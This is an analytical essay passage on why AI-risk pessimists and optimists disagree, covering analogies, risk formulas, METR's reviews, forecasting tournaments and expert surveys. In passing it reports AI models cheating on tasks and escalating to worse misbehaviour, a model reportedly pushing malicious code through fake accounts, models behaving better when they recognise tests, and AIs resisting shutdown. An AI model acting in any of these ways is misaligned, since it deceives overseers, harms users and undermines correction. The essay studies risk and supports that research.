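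### From cheating to catastrophe

A pessimist can treat cheating on a task as a small version of a catastrophe such as human extinction, though the two are far apart in severity. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes that inference. This is another argument from analogy, with low-stakes tasks as the source, and it needs a mechanism that operates in both settings. There is some evidence for one: Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Still, nobody has anything like the astronomers' curve that connects small asteroid impacts to large ones, so a cheating rate can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

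The risk of an AI catastrophe is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that an AI attempts something that would be catastrophic if it worked, and *b* is the chance that the attempt works. If *b* is close to zero because the AI isn't capable enough, we should expect no catastrophe whether *a* is one in a billion or one in ten. The absence of catastrophes so far is therefore good evidence that the product has been small, but weak evidence of how large *a* is.

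METR's judgement of Anthropic's models has this form. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, less because of safeguards or alignment training. In other words, they were relying on a small *b*. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

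Tests of behaviour are supposed to measure something closer to *a*, but they can overstate or understate it. A test for cheating has to offer an opportunity to cheat, so the rate it measures will probably be higher than in work that offers fewer opportunities. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Anthropic and AISI agree that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in the study that followed AISI's incident. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. Training may have improved those models, or they may have known that someone was evaluating them. Their better scores would reflect a lower *a* only if training had improved them.

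Developers can also spoil a test by training models on similar tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, though a developer could still train a model on similar tasks.

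Anthropic also relies partly on precedent. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that experience with its earlier models makes severe, pervasive and so far unnoticed misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. This is an outside-view argument, and it deserves more weight than comparisons with past inventions because its reference class is much closer. But the report lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, the older models would be a poor guide to the newer ones at the time when people most needed guidance.

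The risk could rise even if the cheating rate fell. Suppose a developer cuts *a* to a fifth, roughly the difference between Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate and GPT-6.2 Astra's, while growing capabilities make *b* a hundred times as large. The risk becomes twenty times as high, even though the results of every behavioural test have improved. AISI's researchers found no link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, according to CyberScoop, but they warn that cheating at a constant rate could still do more harm as models get better at it.

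An optimist can answer that *b* also depends on people's defences, which may improve along with the models, and that is a reason to keep measuring both. METR's agreement that the risk was low could become outdated unusually easily, because it rests mainly on the quantity that developers are working hardest to increase. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged catastrophic risk to be low, this time the risk that Anthropic's July models posed by speeding up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Claude Fable 5.2 came out four days after that review, and neither of METR's judgements covers it.

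## Does the difference explain the disagreement?

If pessimists and optimists disagree mainly because one side is talking about possibility and the other about probability, nobody has to be badly wrong. That makes the explanation attractive, but it is hard to refute, since one can usually take a remark about Neanderthals either way. To test it, we have to say what the dispute would look like if this mismatch were its main cause:

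1. Pessimists who offer an analogy would deny that it gives a probability.
2. Optimists would accept that a catastrophe is possible.
3. Few people on either side would use analogies in the other side's way.
4. Explaining the mismatch would bring the two sides' estimates closer together.

The second prediction fits the evidence well. Richards and colleagues, for instance, call extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely but not impossible. The first is right about some pessimists, such as Carlsmith, but not about the forum commenter who counted a dozen human-like species and concluded that the "odds are" against us. The third already looks doubtful, because Alexander's successor species are a rate and the old fear of coffee is a single case. The fourth matters most, because a disagreement caused by a misunderstanding should shrink when people clear up the misunderstanding.

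### A prediction without a number

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, is a good test because it is full of analogies and its title is a prediction. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it, found Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident, and complained that they give metaphors and parables instead of arguments. He thinks the evolution analogy is fine for building intuition but can't settle anything until somebody deals with the differences between evolution and AI training.

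An alignment researcher answered him at length in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which also sets out the blogger's own estimate. He sees five ways in which humanity might escape, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

- Nobody ever builds an AI that could seize power (10%).
- Ordinary training makes such AIs safe (70%).
- Better methods of alignment make them safe (70%).
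- People catch the AIs misbehaving, shut them down and ban them until the problem is solved (60%).
- Even advanced AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

The book's title is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, so one could leave out the first factor, but that raises the result only to 2.9%. He gives another 8% chance to people using AI to cause a catastrophe. He also calls the situation "very dire" and wants the world to do much more about it. So he accepts that the catastrophe is possible and takes it seriously, but his estimate is still very far from Yudkowsky and Soares's.

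His critic replies that the book argues for its thesis, not that readers should give it a probability above 90%. The critic says Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic because they have spent years looking for solutions and found none, and that a reader who became equally pessimistic after one short book would be making a mistake. If this is right, Bentham's Bulldog was attacking a claim about probability that the book doesn't make, which is close to the mismatch that the hypothesis describes.

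The book's wording only partly supports this defence. "Everyone dies" and "you should be 90% sure that everyone dies" are different claims, and evidence for the first may be too weak to establish the second. But people who assert something without qualification imply that they are confident of it, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that everyone dies when they could have written that everyone *might* die. They also call their thesis "an easy call". They say that an AI with strange purposes wouldn't happen to fill the future with flourishing people, and add, "In a sense, that's all there is to it."

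They do express uncertainty in another passage, which Transformer's *Book Review* quotes. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which makes the ladder explode and kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are "not sure at all" that the next rung is the fatal one, but they have no doubt that one of the rungs is. If people can't stop climbing while they remain uncertain, they write, "we predictably die".

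At least one of the book's analogies is also a claim about a base rate. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to attack us with technology that we didn't know was possible. They say this is what "has usually happened" when groups with different levels of technology meet, and give the example of the Aztecs facing guns. This base rate is how often the less advanced group is surprised by the other's technology, not how often it is wiped out.

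*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk, traces their certainty to fast takeoff, the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it, probably by improving itself. In Collier's view, the book's claim that people must succeed on the first try depends on such a leap, yet the book introduces the idea in two sentences and never defends it. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, because without a sudden leap it is hard to see why failure would be certain.

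Collier also worries about superintelligent AI, so both sides think a catastrophe is possible. Their disagreement is not mainly about analogies. Collier notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusions in the 2000s, when he expected programmers to write an AI by hand, and has kept them now that companies train neural networks instead. This suggests that the book's comparisons mostly illustrate a view its authors hold for other reasons.

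The reply to Bentham's Bulldog also contains a good objection to his arithmetic. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps. People underestimate how much one safeguard's failure should lower their confidence in the next, forget other routes to the same outcome, and give every step a middling probability. The same method can make disaster look likely. If humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone gives it a 99% chance of surviving each year, the chance of disaster is 63%.

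Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the objection and says he did take the earlier failures into account. But his result depends heavily on the probabilities he assigns to the three safeguards in the middle of his list. If he gave each a 10% chance of working, his result would be about 52%. Those probabilities concern how AI will behave and how people will respond to it, so they can't be found by counting past species or inventions.

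### Five analogies and their reception

Exchanges about particular analogies show more directly whether people mistake each other's purpose. Two exchanges in the table below need explanation. Transformer's reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares had no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around, given how far we surpass them. A commenter answered that human activity endangers more than half of primate species. The other exchange began when the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested that people who aren't worried think of AI as a tool like Google Maps, and that no tool has ever spun out of control. Ajeya Cotra replied that people wrote the code for Google Maps, whereas they train an AI without deciding how it will work. Barnett objected that serious optimists don't think of AI this way, and Chris Leong answered that lots of people do.

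| Analogy | What the speaker used it for | How the other side took it |
|---|---|---|
| The Neanderthals died out (Grunewald, to Barnett) | Possibility: costly war and gains from trade don't guarantee peace | As a possibility, which Barnett accepted while denying that it shows what happens by default |
| Evolution produced people who invented calorie-free sweeteners (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Illustration, according to their defender | As an argument, and an incomplete one (Bentham's Bulldog) |
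| The Aztecs faced guns (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Base rate, because it "has usually happened" | As an illustration, which Transformer's reviewer praised |
| Humans keep monkeys around (Transformer's reviewer) | Possibility: the more capable species needn't exterminate the other | With a rate, the share of primate species that are endangered |
| Tools have never spun out of control (Wiblin, on behalf of optimists) | Base rate | As a caricature of what optimists think (Barnett) |

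This is one reading of five exchanges, and another reader might classify some of them differently. A proper study would need a random sample and several people to classify each analogy without knowing which side it came from.

The first exchange is the only one in which a pessimist shows that something is possible and an optimist asks how likely it is, and that optimist understood the pessimist's point. The roles are reversed in the exchange about monkeys, where the critic of the pessimists cites a case of survival and the pessimist answers with a proportion. The misunderstanding in the exchange about evolution is about whether the analogy was an argument at all. People do mistake the purpose of each other's analogies, but not in the regular way that the hypothesis requires.

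### Eight weeks of discussion

The best evidence on whether discussion narrows the gap comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either experts on various threats to humanity or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

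Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction and a 12% chance of some AI catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Some readers of the results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little.

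The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, recruited mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

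Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group in which they tried to summarise each other's views. They also forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

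| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned participants' estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. The discussion contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

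Another of the six went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* with other human species was less bleak than the participant had thought. A single extinct species is enough to show that extinction is possible, so this participant must have been using those species as a base rate. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the whole concerned group as starting from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has *often* led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

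The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, but they also used comparisons with animals. One asked whether any society had ever tried to exterminate cockroaches. Another doubted that an AI would make the persistent effort needed to exterminate humanity. A concerned participant with the alias Pascal asked whether it would matter if an AI could do this with less than 0.1% of its resources, and the skeptic agreed that it would. A third skeptic had compared humanity to ants, which people mostly leave alone, but conceded that people might exterminate ants too if it took so small a share of their resources. The skeptics' forecasts therefore depended partly on how much of its resources an AI would need to exterminate humanity, which can't be determined from the comparison with ants.

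Participants on both sides could also explain that showing something is possible doesn't show it is probable. In a survey after the project, Pascal listed among the skeptics' best arguments that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probabilistic forecast. Skeptics accepted that instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being shut down, shows that such behavior is possible, but not that it is likely. Yet the gap between the two sides remained almost as large as before.

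This counts heavily against the fourth prediction, though it isn't a clean test. Only 22 people took part, the organisers chose them because they disagreed, and no moderator offered the distinction as a remedy. Each group summarised the other's arguments well, but some participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

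### Agreement about the next thousand years

The skeptics granted much more than bare possibility. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Both groups also gave a fairly high long-run chance to the set of bad outcomes from AI that Rosenberg and colleagues asked about, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a very large fall in human well-being.

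| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The figures are medians, so the first three rows don't add up to the last.)

Much of the disagreement is therefore about when things will go wrong. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. The two groups also differ about what an AI would want. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median skeptic about 0.02%. The skeptics argued that few of the many goals an AI might have would involve killing everyone. The concerned group answered that an AI with almost any goal might need our resources or see us as a threat.

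The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts together. One of the best they found was a conclusion by METR or a similar organisation on whether AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if METR didn't find these abilities. If METR did find them, both participants would become more worried, but the gap would grow to about 30 points. The break-ins of 2026 don't settle the question, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities.

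Participants gave little weight to what the other side might come to believe. The most informative event for the skeptics would be other superforecasters becoming more worried. The concerned group would learn a great deal from whether five well-known alignment researchers, including Soares and Ngo, said they had halved their estimates, but the median skeptic would learn nothing. "They seem to think very differently to me," one skeptic explained.

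Past accuracy doesn't show which group to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Both groups sometimes expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The experts had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but in July 2026, according to AFP, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores. Accuracy over three years is also weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

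### A tool or a species

People who build AI are divided in a similar way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Their answers tended to form two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and as more like a species than a tool.

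Those are nearly the two reference classes that people argue about. Field didn't study analogies, but the clusters suggest that people may choose a class because of how they already picture AI. Someone who expects a tool will think of ploughs and printing presses, and someone who expects an agent will think of Neanderthals. Their choice of analogy would then result from the disagreement, and correcting the analogy would not remove the disagreement's cause.

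About 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk, and 43% thought that people generally overstate it, so some experts held both views.

Field suspects much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and those who knew it better were less inclined to think people overstate catastrophic risk. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried may also read more about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that trains people in AI safety, so they would know its vocabulary anyway.

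Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. This is weak evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of the disagreement, since a few minutes of reading may not be enough to change anyone's mind. The adversarial collaboration provides stronger evidence, because its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views.

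The survey has other limits. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to respond.

### Pessimism without precedents

If the dispute were mainly about the use of analogies, an argument for pessimism that did without them should escape most of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer one with two premises:

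1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

The philosophers allow that either premise could be false. They ask how humanity could survive over the next few thousand years, and find four main ways. In the first two, the first premise is false because the science proves too hard or people ban the research. In the other two, the second premise is false because the AIs' goals keep them from destroying us or we reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

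Each of these survival stories faces a different difficulty. AI has improved quickly, and may soon help to improve itself. Even if it never became superintelligent, millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. A ban would have to last thousands of years, even though every country and company could gain by breaking it. AIs might come into conflict with us because resources are scarce and because we plan to control them. The more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable our detection methods must be, but there are limits to how reliable we can make them.

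Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The risk is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each instead has a 90% chance of failing, the risk is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist needs unreasonable confidence in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk.

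This argument doesn't depend on Neanderthals or natural selection. It uses past cases only as evidence about particular steps, as in its comparison of a ban on AI research to the treaties against chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning. A reader could reject every comparison between AI and a new species and still accept both premises.

But this argument leads back to the same disagreement. Bentham's Bulldog's five ways to escape are very similar to these four stories, and he multiplied the chances of each one failing to get 2.6%. He agrees with Cappelen and colleagues about the form of the argument, so their remaining dispute is over how likely each safeguard is to work. The dispute over the burden of proof also returns, because Cappelen and colleagues deliberately ask optimists to explain how we will survive instead of asking pessimists to explain how we will die.

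The participants in the adversarial collaboration had the same dispute. Both the skeptics and the concerned group said that long chains of events are unlikely. The skeptics applied this to extinction, which they said would require many things to go wrong, and the concerned group applied it to survival, which they said would require many things to go right.

### Better explanations

The people whose estimates were 0.12% and 20% could state the mismatch between possibility and probability themselves, so it can't be the main cause of the gap between them. Other differences explain more of it.

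Reference classes explain some of the disagreement. The concerned participant who took a less bleak view of other human species lowered their forecast by 5.4 percentage points, a large change for a single fact. But the new forecast, 17.5%, was still nearly 150 times the skeptics' median. In Freitas-Groff's figures, moving almost all the weight from technologies to species also changed the combined estimate by only about two points. If people choose a reference class to fit their picture of AI, as Field's clusters suggest, even the part of the disagreement that reference classes explain may come from differences in those pictures.

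The explanation with the most evidence is that pessimists and optimists have different models of how AI will behave. In Field's survey, the difference is between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent. In Collier's review, it is between slow and fast takeoff, and in the adversarial collaboration, it is between forecasts of when AI will surpass humans and what goals it will have. These differences also explain why the two sides' risk estimates are so far apart. Someone who thinks that each of several safeguards will probably work multiplies several small chances of failure and gets a tiny risk, while someone who expects each to fail gets a large one.

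Standards of proof affect what people want done more than what they believe. Both groups in the collaboration accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that people will go on living safely beside something more intelligent than they are. That is a disagreement about starting probabilities. The two groups could still be close on policy. One skeptic said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

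Different levels of trust in long abstract arguments may best explain why the gap lasts. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Someone who distrusts these arguments won't be persuaded by another one, however good it is. But the causes are hard to separate, because people may distrust long arguments about AI because they think the conclusions are wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why the two groups reason so differently.

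Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would help show whether the skeptics mainly lacked real examples or have a different model of AI. If they lacked examples, the 2026 break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face that year should have raised their forecasts. If they have a different model, they may see these incidents as faults that engineers will fix, and their forecasts should hardly have moved.
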